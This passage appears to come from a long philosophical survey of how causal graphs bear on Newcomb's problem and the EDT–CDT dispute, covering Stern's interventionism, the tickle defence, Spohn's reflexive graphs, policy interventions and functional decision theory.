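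A predictor's errors do not by themselves make the agent's choice an intervention. Stern imagines a predictor who is right 95% of the time by irreducible chance, so every choice has a 95% chance of matching its forecast and nothing anyone does can alter that. The expected payoff is then $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking two. He also imagines a predictor who errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The weather causes these errors, rather than the agent's deliberation, so the deliberation still isn't an intervention. Stern thinks EDT gives the right advice in all these versions, because the agent can do nothing to make the predictor err.

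In other cases the agent plainly can treat her own choice as an intervention. Moriah wants to be a zombie for Halloween and considers dyeing her skin yellow. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so people with yellowish skin are more often tired. But Moriah knows that her wish to look like a zombie has nothing to do with her iron levels, so she should treat the dye as an intervention and ignore the statistics about fatigue.

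Glymour and Meek advise the agent to find out whether the decision is an intervention and then condition on the appropriate event. This covers the cases so far, but Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, objects that it isn't general enough, because an agent may investigate and still not know whether the decision is an intervention.

### Partial confidence

The natural extension is to do both calculations and average them. Let p be the agent's confidence that their decision is an intervention, and assume for now that p is the same whichever act they choose. If the predictor is right 90.5% of the time about people who are not intervening, the running example gives

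Value of one box = p × $500,000 + (1 − p) × $905,000

Value of two boxes = p × $501,000 + (1 − p) × $96,000.

An agent who is 50% confident values one box at $702,500 and two at $298,500. The acts tie when the $1,000 advantage of two boxes under intervention balances the $809,000 advantage of one box without it:

p × $1,000 = (1 − p) × $809,000, so p = 809/810, or about 0.9988.

An agent should therefore take both boxes only if they think the chance that they are *not* intervening is less than 1 in 810. Stern's own figure, for a predictor who is right 95% of the time, is an 899/900 chance that they are intervening.

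The result hardly changes if we drop the assumption that p is the same for both acts. Let p₁ be the agent's confidence that they are intervening given that they take one box, and p₂ the same confidence given that they take two. Taking two boxes is then better only if p₁ + p₂ exceeds 809/405, or about 1.9975. Even if the agent is certain that taking two boxes would be an intervention (p₂ = 1), p₁ must still exceed about 0.9975.

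We have to be careful about whom the accuracy figure describes. In another of Stern's examples, ten out of a hundred subjects have temporarily received libertarian free will, meaning that nothing earlier determines their choice, and none of them knows it. The predictor is right about all the other ninety and, by luck, about half of the ten, which makes 95% overall. A subject should be 10% confident of being one of the ten. If we combined that 10% with an accuracy of 95% for everyone else, we would count the same errors twice. The predictor never errs about the ninety, so with equally many forecasts of each kind for the ten, one box is worth

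0.1 × $500,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $950,000,

and two are worth

0.1 × $501,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $51,000.

These are the values an evidentialist gets by conditioning on the act and using the overall record, without asking who is free. The running example can be read the same way. Agents who act out of character 5% of the time are like agents who follow their predisposition 90% of the time and toss a fair coin the other 10%. If the toss counts as an intervention, the predictor is right about the other choices 95% of the time, and the mixture again gives $905,000 and $96,000. An agent who thinks they are typical of the population in the record therefore doesn't need to estimate p. They need it only if the record leaves out people like them, or if they have a special reason to think they are freer than most.

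Many causal decision theorists would refuse to take the average, because they see no reason to give the evidential figures any weight, however small p is. Even if my predisposition makes me take both boxes, taking them doesn't remove a million dollars from anywhere, so p is irrelevant to a two-boxer of Lewis's kind. The average makes sense to someone who has accepted the first step of Glymour and Meek's argument.

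### Different ways of failing to intervene

Stern rejects the average too, for another reason. Suppose Moriah learns that children with a weird obsession with Halloween tend to dye their skin, and that their schoolmates tend to ostracise them for the obsession, not for the dye. The graph is

Iron deficiency → Yellowish skin, Iron deficiency → Fatigue, Obsession → Yellowish skin, Obsession → Ostracism.

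Moriah doesn't know whether she has the obsession. It might be making her want the dye, so she can no longer be sure that she is intervening.

Suppose that 10% of all children suffer from fatigue, compared with 40% of those with yellowish skin, and that Moriah is 50% confident that she is intervening. The average then gives her a 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25% chance of fatigue if she uses the dye. But she is certain that her iron levels play no part in her decision. Her doubt is about the obsession, and averaging lets that doubt affect her answer to a question about iron.

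The mistake is to condition on having yellowish skin, which has several causes, when Moriah's uncertainty concerns the causes of her intention. Stern therefore adds a node I for the intention, with an arrow to the act. The agent lists the causal hypotheses they take seriously, each consisting of a graph and the chances that go with it. For each hypothesis K, they calculate the expected payoff conditional on the intention, then average over the hypotheses:

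Value of a = Σ Pr(K) × E[U | I = a, K].

Moriah has two hypotheses, one in which nothing in the graph influences her intention and one in which the obsession does. Iron deficiency doesn't influence it in either, so the chance of fatigue stays at 10%. If 5% of all children are ostracised, but 25% of those who form this intention when the obsession can influence it, the rule gives her a 15% chance of ostracism. Stern thinks she is right to take that into account.

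The rule generalises a variant of Lewis's CDT from Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017). That variant used do(A = a) within each hypothesis and so assumed that the agent was certain of intervening. In the running example, the new rule gives the same answer as the simple average, because A and the forecast have only one common cause, C, which either influences the intention or doesn't. If the agent reliably does what they intend, the acts again tie at 809/810.

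*Diagnosing Newcomb's Problem with Causal Graphs* (2018) uses the rule for the purpose Glymour and Meek had in mind for EDT. On Stern's account, one-boxers and two-boxers could both adopt the rule and disagree about how to represent an agent rather than about norms, though they would have to give up EDT's formula.

The rule works well in an example the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent wants psychopaths dead, but not if the agent is one, and is convinced that only a psychopath would press the button. According to CDT, an agent who starts out thinking they are probably not a psychopath should press it, since pressing doesn't make anyone a psychopath. Most philosophers think pressing is a mistake, though Arif Ahmed has argued that it is rational. Under Stern's rule, the agent should not press, even if they think perhaps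 1% of those who press the button are acting freely.

It does worse with the smoking lesion. In the earlier calculation, smoking was worth −15 and abstaining −16 under intervention, while conditioning gave −24 for smoking and about −12 for abstaining. If we use the conditional figures for the hypothesis that the gene influences the intention, the agent should smoke only if they are more than about 92% confident that they are intervening. Nearly everyone else in the debate thinks that smoking is rational whatever the agent believes about free will, and many evidentialists have worked hard to show that EDT also recommends it.

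Stern accepts the consequence. He says it would be unreasonable for the agent to be certain that their genes have no influence on their intention, and that if the genes do have an influence, choosing to smoke raises the objective probability of cancer. But this is the probability of cancer conditional on the choice. Causal decision theorists have always accepted that it rises, but they deny that this gives anyone a reason to abstain. Readers who were already sure that the agent should smoke in the smoking lesion case will probably treat the case as evidence against Stern's rule.

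### Schwarz against interventions

Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the word "intervention" has misled people. In the technical sense, an intervention is a separate event that causes the act independently of the act's other causes, and a real choice need not involve any such event. Yet, as he observes in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, it sounds obvious that someone who faces a real choice is free to intervene.

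Suppose the predisposition completely determines the act, and all the errors are the predictor's, who misreads 9.5% of agents. The record would look the same as in the running example, but A would have no error term, so nothing could serve as the intervention. Schwarz doesn't think this would stop the agent from choosing. Hardly anyone believes that robots have libertarian free will, yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory because they want to program robots.

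Suppose instead that A does have an error term, consisting of random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles. These meet the technical definition of an intervention, since they move the hand and have nothing to do with the forecast. But they don't respond to the agent's beliefs or desires. An agent who conditions on do(A = one) would be asking what to expect if their arm twitched towards the opaque box, which is a strange way to evaluate a decision.

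Schwarz adds a difficulty that he credits to Stern. If an agent is unsure of the objective chances, even an intervention can be evidence, for that agent, about things the intervention doesn't affect. This depends on whether an agent's degrees of belief must obey the Markov condition.

The first two difficulties are serious for Glymour and Meek because their causal decision theorist conditions on an event, so there has to be such an event. They are less serious for someone who uses the truncated factorisation only to work out what would happen *if* something set the act. We can ask that about a robot whose program determines everything it does, just as we can ask what would happen if the moon were twice as heavy. But a two-boxer who takes this approach no longer believes that a decision is an intervention. They think agents should choose by a hypothetical calculation even when nothing is intervening,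 and evidentialists disagree. This is a disagreement about rationality, which Glymour and Meek had hoped to explain away.

Schwarz's own proposal returns to the versions of CDT that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed in the early 1980s. The agent lists hypotheses about how the payoff depends on the act, calculates the expected payoff of each act within each hypothesis by ordinary conditioning, and averages the results using their present confidence in the hypotheses:

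Value of a = Σ Pr(K) × E[U | A = a, K].

In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. If the agent considers them equally likely, the formula gives the same $500,000 and $501,000 as intervening, without using the do-operator. Schwarz calls Stern's 2017 rule "doubly causal" because it averages over hypotheses in this way and also intervenes within each one. He argues that the averaging is enough.

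In *IDT again*, Schwarz reports that a conversation with Stern soon persuaded him that combining this with causal graphs is not so easy. If each hypothesis is to be a causal model, it has to satisfy the usual axioms, including Minimality, which forbids arrows that could be removed without violating the Markov condition. On the hypothesis that the box is empty, the forecast was certainly "two" whatever the agent's predisposition, so the arrow C → P is redundant and the model violates Minimality. If we instead let the forecast depend on the predisposition, taking one box becomes evidence that the box is full, even within the hypothesis that it is empty.

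The orthodox alternative is a single model that includes the predictor's known success rate. But the agent should then be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever they decide, so the decision can hardly be an error term. Schwarz concludes that Stern's rule would also recommend taking one box, and says he is even more sceptical than before about using causal models in decision theory.

This may concede too much. The two-boxer doesn't need a separate causal model for each state of the box. They can keep the four-node graph, hold the forecast fixed at each of its values in turn, and average over them:

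Σ Pr(P = x) × E[U | A = a, P = x].

This also gives $500,000 and $501,000. The formula is the one Peña derived for an act's direct causes, with P in place of C. It agrees with the truncated factorisation because conditioning on the forecast blocks the only non-causal path between the act and the payoff. The graph is still needed to show that the act does not affect P, but no event in the story has to count as an intervention.

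## Motives and decisions as nodes in the graph

In the four-node graph, an arrow goes directly from the agent's predisposition, C, to the act, A. The graph has no node for the stage in between, where the agent weighs reasons and decides. Two philosophers gave this stage its own node. Ellery Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), tried to show that EDT and CDT make the same recommendations, so that followers of both should take two boxes. Wolfgang Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), argues that followers of CDT should take only one.

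Let D be the decision, meaning the agent's beliefs and desires together with the intention they lead to. Both graphs contain the arrows D → A, A → U and P → U. They differ in what the predictor detects:

Eells: X → P, X → D

Spohn: D → P

In Eells's graph, the predictor detects a hidden cause, X, that also shapes the decision. In Spohn's graph, the predictor detects the decision itself.

### The tickle defence

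According to Eells, a hidden cause X can get a rational person to take one box only by giving them beliefs and desires D that make one box look like the better choice. X therefore influences the act A only through D. Eells also assumes that the agent accepts this account and knows their own beliefs and desires when they choose. That knowledge blocks the path A ← D ← X → P at D, so the agent learns nothing new about the forecast P from the act.

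Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after a simpler version of the idea. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) describes an agent whose left little finger tickles whenever the million is in the box. Once the agent has noticed whether the finger tickles, their choice gives no further evidence about the money. Eells replaces the tickle with the agent's knowledge of their own beliefs and desires, which he calls a "metatickle".

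To apply this to the running example, suppose that D always matches X, so that either can play the part of C. An agent who reflects and finds a predisposition to one-boxing knows that the predictor probably found it too. The million is in the box with probability 0.95, whichever act they condition on:

E[U | A = one, C = one] = 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000

E[U | A = two, C = one] = 0.95 × $1,001,000 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $951,000.

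By the same calculation, an agent who finds that it is predisposed to two-box expects $50,000 from one-boxing and $51,000 from two-boxing. Both agents should therefore take both boxes, and they can work this out by conditioning alone.

The smoking lesion problem has the same result if the gene causes smoking by making people want to smoke. Someone who notices this desire already has evidence that they carry the gene, and smoking gives them no further evidence.

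A craving is easy to notice, but people may not be able to detect whatever the predictor detects. If they can, the problem changes. Among agents who know they are predisposed to one-box, the predictor is right for 95% of those who take one box but only 5% of those who take two. Neal requires the accuracy to stay the same whatever the agent knows, including any inclination they notice while deliberating, so he would not count this as Newcomb's problem. He also objects to Eells's assumption that all players are rational, because perfectly rational players would all make the same choice and predicting it would take no skill.

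David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something other than their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong their desires are.

### Whether deliberation removes the correlation

The defence works only if the agent has this self-knowledge by the time they choose. Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, suggested that the agent gains it at the end of deliberation, when their beliefs and desires have settled. Brian Skyrms tested this suggestion with a model of deliberation that Huttegger describes.

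Let q be the agent's current probability that they will take both boxes. It rises when two-boxing has the higher conditional expectation and falls when one-boxing does. Let the gap be the probability of the million given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expectation when the gap exceeds 0.001, because the extra $1,000 is a thousandth of the million. Skyrms assumes that the gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act, since by then they know their own mind.

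Suppose the gap is 3.24 × q × (1 − q). An agent who is evenly undecided then has a gap of 0.81, as in the running example, and starts to lean towards one box. The gap shrinks as they become surer of one-boxing. When q is about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001, the two acts tie, and deliberation stops. If the agent became any surer, two-boxing would look better and their confidence in one-boxing would fall again. They end up 99.97% sure that they will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". An agent becomes certain of taking both boxes only if they start out more than 99.97% sure of doing so.

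Huttegger thinks this agent stops too soon. The act and the forecast are still correlated when the two expectations tie, so the agent might learn something by reflecting further. In his own model, the gap keeps shrinking regardless of q. The agent may lean towards taking one box for a while, but starts to lean towards taking both once the gap falls below 0.001, and eventually becomes certain of taking both.

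This reconciles EDT with CDT only if reflection can remove nearly all of the correlation. Huttegger accepts that it may not, for instance when the agent believes that the predictor knows more than they do about how they decide. He says that such an agent doesn't see themselves as acting with "integrity", because they think that something besides their beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what they choose. That belief may be uncomfortable, but the predictor's record could be good evidence for it. If the hidden information leaves a gap of even two thousandths, EDT still recommends one box.

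### Follow-through, slips and popcorn

Stern describes a predictor who considers both the agent's inclination and whether the agent will follow through on it. Let Z be whatever makes some people abandon their inclinations at the last moment. The graph then has the extra arrows Z → A and Z → P, and knowing D does not block the path A ← Z → P.

Suppose an agent knows that they are inclined to take one box, and that the predictor is correct for 90.5% of the people who follow this inclination and 90.5% of those who abandon it. Conditioning on the act gives an expected payoff of $905,000 for one box and $96,000 for two, the same as if the agent knew nothing about their motives. Eells originally assumed that the common cause makes its effects independent of each other. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (published online in 2022), Eells and Sober defend EDT without that assumption, relying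 instead on claims about rational deliberation. Stern's predictor is a problem for any version of the defense that needs the agent's self-knowledge to screen off the act from the prediction.

Bas van Fraassen suggested a similar case in which two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. Either might decide one thing and do the opposite, and if one slips in this way, the other probably does too. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* explains that self-knowledge doesn't help here, because the slips do not come from the prisoners' beliefs, desires or deliberation.

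Van Fraassen's case is also a counterexample to a rule that Jeffrey had proposed to fix EDT. Jeffrey called an act ratifiable if it would be at least as good as the alternatives, supposing the agent had finally decided on it. If we treat C in the running example as the final decision, one-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent who has decided on it expects $950,000 from going through with it and $951,000 from taking both boxes. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent who has decided on it expects $51,000 from taking both boxes and $50,000 from taking one. But if slips in carrying out the decision are correlated with the forecast, an agent who has decided on two boxes may have reason to hope that they will slip and take only one.

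Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, finds it hard to believe that the prisoners' slips, their failures to carry out their decisions, would be correlated. A stroke or a truck might stop one prisoner, but would hardly stop both. Correlated slips are easier to believe in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has examined the agent and might have noticed that the agent was impulsive.

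In his main objection, Sobel grants that deliberation removes the whole correlation. Someone at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the stand has sold out. They also believe that the cinema flashes a subliminal advertisement when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that they will almost certainly not go to the stand unless the advertisement influences them. Going would therefore be a near-certain sign that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends going. As they become surer that they will go, they also become surer that there is popcorn. By the end they are almost certain of both, and going still looks best to them even though their act is no longer evidence of anything.

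CDT tells the agent to stay seated, because they began nearly sure that there was no popcorn and have received no outside evidence since. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's beliefs about the opaque box don't matter once the correlation is gone, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether it is full or empty. In the popcorn case, neither act is better whether or not there is popcorn, so the agent's final beliefs matter, and EDT has led them to the wrong ones. The tickle defence can therefore succeed in Newcomb's problem without making EDT agree with CDT in general.

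### The toxin puzzle

Spohn was a committed two-boxer from 1976 until a few years before he wrote his defence of one-boxing. He had come to find the two-boxers' usual complaint, that the game rewards irrationality, "self-pitying". His argument begins with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983.

A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner, the "cerebroscope", will check your intention at midnight, and the reward depends only on its reading, not on whether you drink. By noon the scan will be over, so you will have no reason to drink. You know this in advance, so it seems that you can't honestly form the intention.

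Spohn draws the situation in two kinds of graph. What he calls a decision graph contains the acts still open to the agent and the events that matter to them, but not the decision. Its act nodes have no parents. For the toxin puzzle it is

Drinking → Illness, Scan → Reward.

Drinking has no influence on the reward here, so the agent should leave the glass alone.

A reflexive decision graph adds the decision as a node. Each act has exactly one decision as its only parent, but a decision may have effects besides the act, since other people can often read our intentions from our faces and gestures. If you make up your mind at noon, the new node only adds the arrow Decision → Drinking, and you should still refuse. If you make up your mind before midnight, the graph is

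Decision → Drinking → Illness, Decision → Scan → Reward.

Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $500 and the scanner is reliable. Deciding to drink is then worth $9,500 and deciding not to is worth nothing, so you should decide to drink. At noon you carry out the decision without thinking about it again.

For Spohn, being decided includes an intention not to reconsider. He points out that people often go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning, or settle on a holiday months in advance. Such plans usually still make sense when the time comes, but drinking the toxin doesn't. A sceptic can accept that early decisions are common and still doubt that a rational person could decide in advance to drink the toxin. But the offer at least arrives while there is still time to decide.

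### Setting the decision instead of the act

In Newcomb's problem, Spohn's reflexive graph is

D → A, D → P, A → U, P → U.

This is the four-node graph with the decision in place of the predisposition, so we can let C stand for the decision and reuse the running example's numbers. Setting C instead of A gives the figures calculated earlier for training the agent before the examination, $950,050 for one box and $50,950 for two. An agent who can still set C should decide on one box. CDT gives the same answer because the decision causes the forecast in this graph.

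The tickle defence uses the same probabilities:

| | Act: one box | Act: two boxes | Average, if the act matches C 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = one | $950,000 | $951,000 | $950,050 |
| C = two | $50,000 | $51,000 | $50,950 |

Eells compares the two acts within a row, and taking two boxes is better by $1,000. Spohn compares the rows, and deciding to take one box is better by $899,100. Both calculations are correct, so the dispute is about whether C is already fixed when the agent chooses.

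Spohn agrees with Eells that agents know their own decision when they make it. If he used this knowledge to evaluate the acts, he would be comparing acts within a row and would get Eells's answer. He therefore removes the knowledge from the model before evaluating the acts, arguing that a belief about what one is deciding plays no part in producing the decision.

### An arrow left by a missing node

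Spohn also wants the ordinary decision graph, which omits the decision node D, to recommend one box. He derives this graph by removing D from the reflexive graph. Under his general rule, when a node is removed, any two of its effects are joined by an arrow from the earlier to the later, to preserve their correlation. The forecast P comes before the act A, so the rule would give P → A. But a decision graph has no arrows into acts. Deleting P → A would leave A → U ← P, and CDT would recommend two boxes again.

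Spohn therefore changes the rule for decisions so that the arrow always runs from the act to the decision's other effects, even if they happened earlier, which gives A → P. He calls this a "shadow arrow" and denies that it stands for backward causation. It only records that the act and the forecast had a common cause that the smaller graph omits. With the predictor's usual accuracy of 90.5%, the graph with this arrow gives expected payoffs of $905,000 for one box and $96,000 for two. These differ from the figures for setting the decision only because agents sometimes fail to do what they decided. If they never failed, both methods would give $950,000 and $51,000.

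People also draw this arrow when they mistake the correlation for a causal influence, but Spohn has a reason for it. Suppose the cerebroscope scans you at midnight and prints its result either at eleven the next morning or at one in the afternoon. Under the unmodified rule, the graph would keep an arrow from drinking at noon to the later printout but lose the arrow between drinking and the earlier one. Yet your decision causes the printout in the same way in both cases. Spohn concludes that the time of printing should make no difference, so both arrows should start from the act.

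We could also treat the two printouts alike by drawing neither arrow. Forcing you to drink at noon would not change the printout, whether it came before or after noon. A two-boxer will prefer this because it keeps the ordinary meaning of an arrow. The shadow arrow is useful only to someone who already thinks that choosing an act amounts to setting the decision behind it.

### When the desire itself causes cancer

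Spohn's recommendation differs from plain EDT, because he doesn't think that every correlation between an act and something the agent cares about should count. He illustrates the difference with two versions of the smoking story:

Gene version: Gene → Desire → Smoking, Gene → Cancer

Desire version: Desire → Smoking, Desire → Cancer

In the desire version, wanting to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. In both versions, smoking is harmless but smokers get cancer more often. Spohn says that the agent should smoke in the gene version, but that in the desire version they should not smoke or even want to.

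Suppose, as before, that smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100. In the gene version, giving someone the desire to smoke or taking it away doesn't change their chance of cancer, so smoking is better by 1, as it was when we set the act. In the desire version, suppose the desire raises the chance of cancer from 10% to 40%. Someone who wants to smoke and does so can expect −39, compared with −10 for someone who has no desire and doesn't smoke. The gene version corresponds to Eells's graph, in which changing the decision doesn't change the forecast, and the desire version to Spohn's, in which it does.

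Someone who already has the desire has a 40% chance of cancer whether they smoke or not, so smoking is worth −39 and abstaining −40. Under the tickle defence, they should therefore smoke in both versions. Spohn's advice not to have the desire is good for anyone who can still follow it, but people can't usually get rid of a craving by considering its side effects. An intention is easier to change, but in Newcomb's problem a new intention affects the forecast only if the agent forms it before the predictor examines them.

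### Committed before considering the question

In the usual story, the agent learns about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, so for D to cause the forecast, the agent must have decided before learning about them. Spohn accepts this and suggests that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers the commitment by deliberating, while the predictor had already observed the agent's consistent rationality. He compares the commitment to beliefs people hold without having considered them, such as the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that his suggestion sounds strange and "may be the weak part" of his account, but insists that it is the only weak part.

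The comparison with polar bears doesn't help much. Almost everyone immediately gives the same answer about polar bears, whereas many people who hear Newcomb's problem are drawn to both answers. Spohn's own history also raises a difficulty for his view. A predictor who examined him in the 1980s would have found a convinced two-boxer, but he later became a one-boxer by thinking further about the problem.

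Neal's general objection is that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. His conditions for Newcomb's problem explicitly leave participants free to do this after the predictor has filled the boxes.

Spohn's paper contains an answer to the worry about reconsidering. He imagines a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later is just as firm about not wanting to. An observer can say she decided twice. But a reflexive graph represents the agent's own view at the time of deciding, and someone who expects to decide again later has not yet decided, so Spohn allows only one decision node for each act.

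The answer explains why an agent can't plan to reconsider a real decision, but it doesn't show that the person in front of the boxes has already made one. If they are seriously weighing one box against two, by Spohn's own test they haven't decided yet. Their decision will come after the forecast and can't have caused it. Eells's graph is then the right one, and Spohn agrees that taking both boxes is rational in that graph.

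The forum discussion *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* quotes an outline of Spohn's later work, which adds that we also decide when to decide, and can choose to commit ourselves early. Committing early helps someone who receives the scientist's offer in the evening, but not someone who first hears of the boxes after the predictor has finished.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to remove the weak premise. They treat the decision as a process that begins at or before the predictor's interview and ends with the act, and in which the agent can change their mind several times. The common cause of the act and the forecast is then the first stage of this process. They compare the process to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, but a golfer who plans to stop the swing at that point will hit the ball badly, because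 the body can't perform the first half of a good swing without the second.

The amendment answers Neal's complaint that people reconsider, since the predictor may foresee that too. But it also divides the decision into an early stage, which influences the forecast, and a late stage, which does not. Changing only the late stage would leave the million where it was, just as catching the club right after it struck the ball would not affect the shot. Viger and colleagues reply that such a change would conflict with the agent's psychological history and so would not be rational. This seems too strict, since people often change their minds because they have heard a better argument. Viger and colleagues do agree that a friend who replaced the agent after the interview should take both boxes, because the predictor never examined the friend.

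A causal decision theorist can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which a rational person who expects to face Newcomb's problem cultivates a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is itself irrational. In the running example, acquiring the disposition before the examination is worth $899,100, and acting against it afterwards adds $1,000. But an agent who is sure to act against the disposition may not have the one the predictor is looking for.

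## Intervening on a policy or on the output of an algorithm

We can use Pearl's rule to calculate what happens once we set a node, but the rule doesn't specify which node stands for an agent's options. Anna Salamon (2009) points out in *Decision theory* that an agent built around a causal graph could consider different values of at least three things: its act, its physical make-up, or the output of the computation it runs. The same surgery leads to different recommendations depending on which node the agent uses.

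### Three nodes to operate on

Let L be the output of the agent's computation, and let C be its physical make-up, which the predictor has examined. The three graphs are

Act: A → U, P → U

Make-up: C → A, C → P, A → U, P → U

Output: L → A, L → P, A → U, P → U

The first graph omits the parents of A because intervening on A would cut their arrows into it anyway. An agent who sets A must treat its act as unrelated to the forecast, so it takes both boxes, for an expected payoff of $501,000 rather than the $500,000 from taking one. An agent who sets C takes one box, because the expected payoff is $950,050 for one box and $50,950 for two. If the act and the forecast each match L with probability 0.95, setting L gives the same expected payoffs as setting C.

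Salamon distinguishes C from L with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this case, the other player is an alien who has never examined the agent but probably runs the same algorithm. An agent who sets C defects, because changing the agent's brain would not change the alien's. An agent who sets L cooperates, because L has an arrow to both players' choices.

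An agent who sets L sometimes takes both boxes. One commenter on the post imagined a predictor who looks only at a coloured dot on the agent's forehead. A red dot marks people with a brain disorder that makes them take one box, and everyone with a blue dot has so far taken two. No output of the agent's algorithm would change the dot's colour, so there is no arrow L → P, and the agent should take both boxes. The same holds for Neal's predictor, who goes by height. We can draw L → P only if the predictor somehow works out where the agent's reasoning leads.

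### Giving every variable a mechanism

MacDermott and colleagues propose a more systematic way to put the agent's make-up into a graph. In their *mechanised* causal graphs, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, called its mechanism, whose value is the variable's conditional distribution given its other parents. The act's mechanism is the policy node.

In the running example, "take one box 95% of the time" is one value of the policy node and "take one box 5% of the time" is another, so C was already a policy node with two values. The mechanism of the prediction is the method by which the predictor arrives at a forecast for this agent. It depends on the agent's policy, which gives the arrows

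Policy → A, Policy → Method, Method → P, A → U, P → U.

The payoff has a mechanism too, but the table of payoffs is fixed, so we can leave it out.

Let O be whatever the agent has observed before acting. The three rules are then

Conditioning on the act: E[U | A = a, O = o]

Setting the act: E[U | do(A = a), O = o]

Setting the policy: E[U | do(Policy = π)]

The third formula does not condition on O, because a policy already specifies an act for each possible observation. This matters if the boxes are transparent, but in the ordinary problem the agent observes nothing relevant, so O can be ignored.

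Conditioning on the act A leaves two paths to the payoff U open. One is the arrow A → U, which carries the extra $1,000. The other is A ← Policy → Method → P → U, along which the act is evidence about the policy and therefore about the forecast P. Setting A removes the arrow Policy → A, so the act affects the payoff only through the extra $1,000. Setting the policy instead affects the payoff along two causal paths, Policy → A → U and Policy → Method → P → U, so the forecast changes as an effect of the policy.

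To collect data for the third rule, we would randomly assign policies instead of acts, and do so before the examination, for instance by training people. MacDermott and colleagues call this rule "updateless CDT" when the graph is an ordinary causal one. It recommends taking one box without assuming any unusual kind of causation, but an agent already standing in front of the boxes cannot carry out the intervention in the formula.

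### Two calculators and the Markov condition

L is a stranger node than the policy because a computation's output is a mathematical fact. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argues that some causal graphs give wrong probabilities without such a node.

Imagine two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. We have inspected every transistor in both and know that they will do it correctly, but we have not done the multiplication ourselves. A reliable source says the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and we consider these equally likely. No signal can pass between the calculators in time. The physical graph is

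Factory → Calculator 1 → Display 1, Factory → Calculator 2 → Display 2.

We know the complete state of both calculators. By the Markov condition, their displays should therefore be independent, with a 1/4 chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. A ticket that pays $100 in that event would then be worth $25, but no reasonable person would pay even ten cents for it. To get the probabilities right, we have to add a node for the product of 678 and 987, with an arrow to each display.

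Even after we fully inspect the two calculators, our uncertainty about their displays is correlated, because we still don't know the product they both compute. If the displays instead depended on the result of a die roll, sealed in two envelopes, fully inspecting the envelopes would make any remaining uncertainty about the two displays independent. Our uncertainty about the product is about what follows from things we already know, so a reasoner who saw every logical consequence of its beliefs would never need the extra node. The node represents this uncertainty about a computation, which follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as uncertainty about a physical cause. Yudkowsky therefore warns against picturing the product as a Platonic object that pushes on the displays.

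His version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. At seven o'clock the experimenters copy him, run the copy to see which boxes it takes, and fill the opaque box accordingly. Andy chooses at eight. An observer who has a complete record of Andy's state at seven, but can't compute the choice it leads to, still expects Andy and the copy to choose alike. A purely physical graph can't represent this expectation, because their shared state at seven would screen off one choice from the other. The graph therefore needs L, with arrows to both choices.

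A causal decision theorist might reply that the missing node is only the predisposition C, described as "whatever this brain state leads to". But nobody can tell what the brain state leads to without doing the computation, so a node described this way is the same one Yudkowsky proposes.

Yudkowsky then criticises CDT itself. In his example, Bob, a causal decision theorist, watches a thousand games and correctly predicts the contents of the box from each player's choice. When his own turn comes, he deletes the arrows into his act and treats the contents as unrelated to it. Yudkowsky asks why Bob considers himself a special case. He also objects that when Bob works out what would happen if he took one box, Bob imagines the same computation giving one result in his head and another in the simulation, which he can see is impossible.

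The Markov argument shows that L belongs in the graph when the predictor runs or models the agent's reasoning. It does not show that the agent should intervene on L, and Yudkowsky says that drawing such a diagram does not commit anyone to a particular decision rule. Bob could add the node and still set A, which cuts L → A and makes taking both boxes $1,000 better than taking one. The charge of inconsistency is also weaker when the predictor is fallible. In the running example, 9.5% of forecasts are wrong, so an act can differ from the forecast without contradiction.

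### Functional decision theory

The decision rule that uses L is called timeless decision theory in Yudkowsky's paper. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, developed a successor, functional decision theory (FDT), in which the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results. In the letters used here, the value of an output is

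E[U | do(L = a)].

L has to stand for what FDT recommends given the agent's model of the world, so the model contains a node for a computation that takes the model itself as input. This is less circular than it looks, because the agent can include the node without knowing its value, and a theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to build programs that contain descriptions of themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. For example, a working calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo that add the same numbers both depend on the same sum. If both are also pink, their colours are not connected in this way, because choosing a green calculator in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a clerk who writes down what the Paris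 calculator displays would have written something else if the sum had been different.

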